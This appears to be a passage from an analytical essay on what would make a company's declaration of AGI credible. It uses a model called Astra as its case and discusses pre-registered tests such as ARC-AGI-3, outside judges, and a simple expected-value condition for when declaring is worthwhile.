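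Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Contrary to Goertzel and Bach, he argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig made this argument in a 2023 essay, so he didn't loosen his definition to include Astra. But he works for a company that makes such models, and his definition does little to show whether a system can do anyone's job.

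A changed standard is easier to trust if the critic explains what the old test failed to measure and states what result would settle the new one. Gary Marcus had stated such a result before Astra existed. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus could point to this published list when he rejected Huang's claim.

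### What would make a declaration credible

The criteria have to be public before anyone knows how the new model will do. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) described the games in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, about five months before Astra's release, so nobody could suspect them of choosing the games to suit it. To declare AGI, a developer would also have to fix the harness, the cost limit, the number of runs and the people to compare the model with in advance, so that it couldn't choose the most flattering combination afterwards. It would also need to say which scores would be sufficient, which ARC Prize deliberately did not do.

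Someone other than the developer should run the tests. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to this, because its panel could have rejected a declaration of AGI. A competitor might be a more convincing judge, since it would gain by finding failures. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, Ehsan (2026) reports that the two companies drafted contracts to test each other's models before dropping the plan. Private government review is less useful. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release, but Forlini reports that Brockman declined to explain how the process worked.

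The developer should also lose something if it is wrong. Suppose a declaration earns a company G if outside judges confirm it and costs the company L if they reject it. If the company thinks it has a probability q of being right, declaring AGI is worthwhile only when q × G is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means

q > L / (G + L)

If a company would lose nothing from a rejected declaration of AGI, it should declare however unlikely it is to be right. If it would gain $1 billion from a confirmed declaration and lose $1 billion from a rejected one, it needs to be more than 50% sure. If the gain stayed the same but the possible loss were $9 billion, it would need to be more than 90% sure, and outsiders could infer something about its own test results from its willingness to declare.

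A company could make a false claim of AGI expensive for itself by paying a large deposit to the judges in advance or by promising refunds to customers. The legal risk of a false statement in a stock-market prospectus already has a similar but weaker effect. If OpenAI stated in its prospectus that it had built AGI, and defined the term, that would therefore be better evidence than anything Brockman or Huang said in September.
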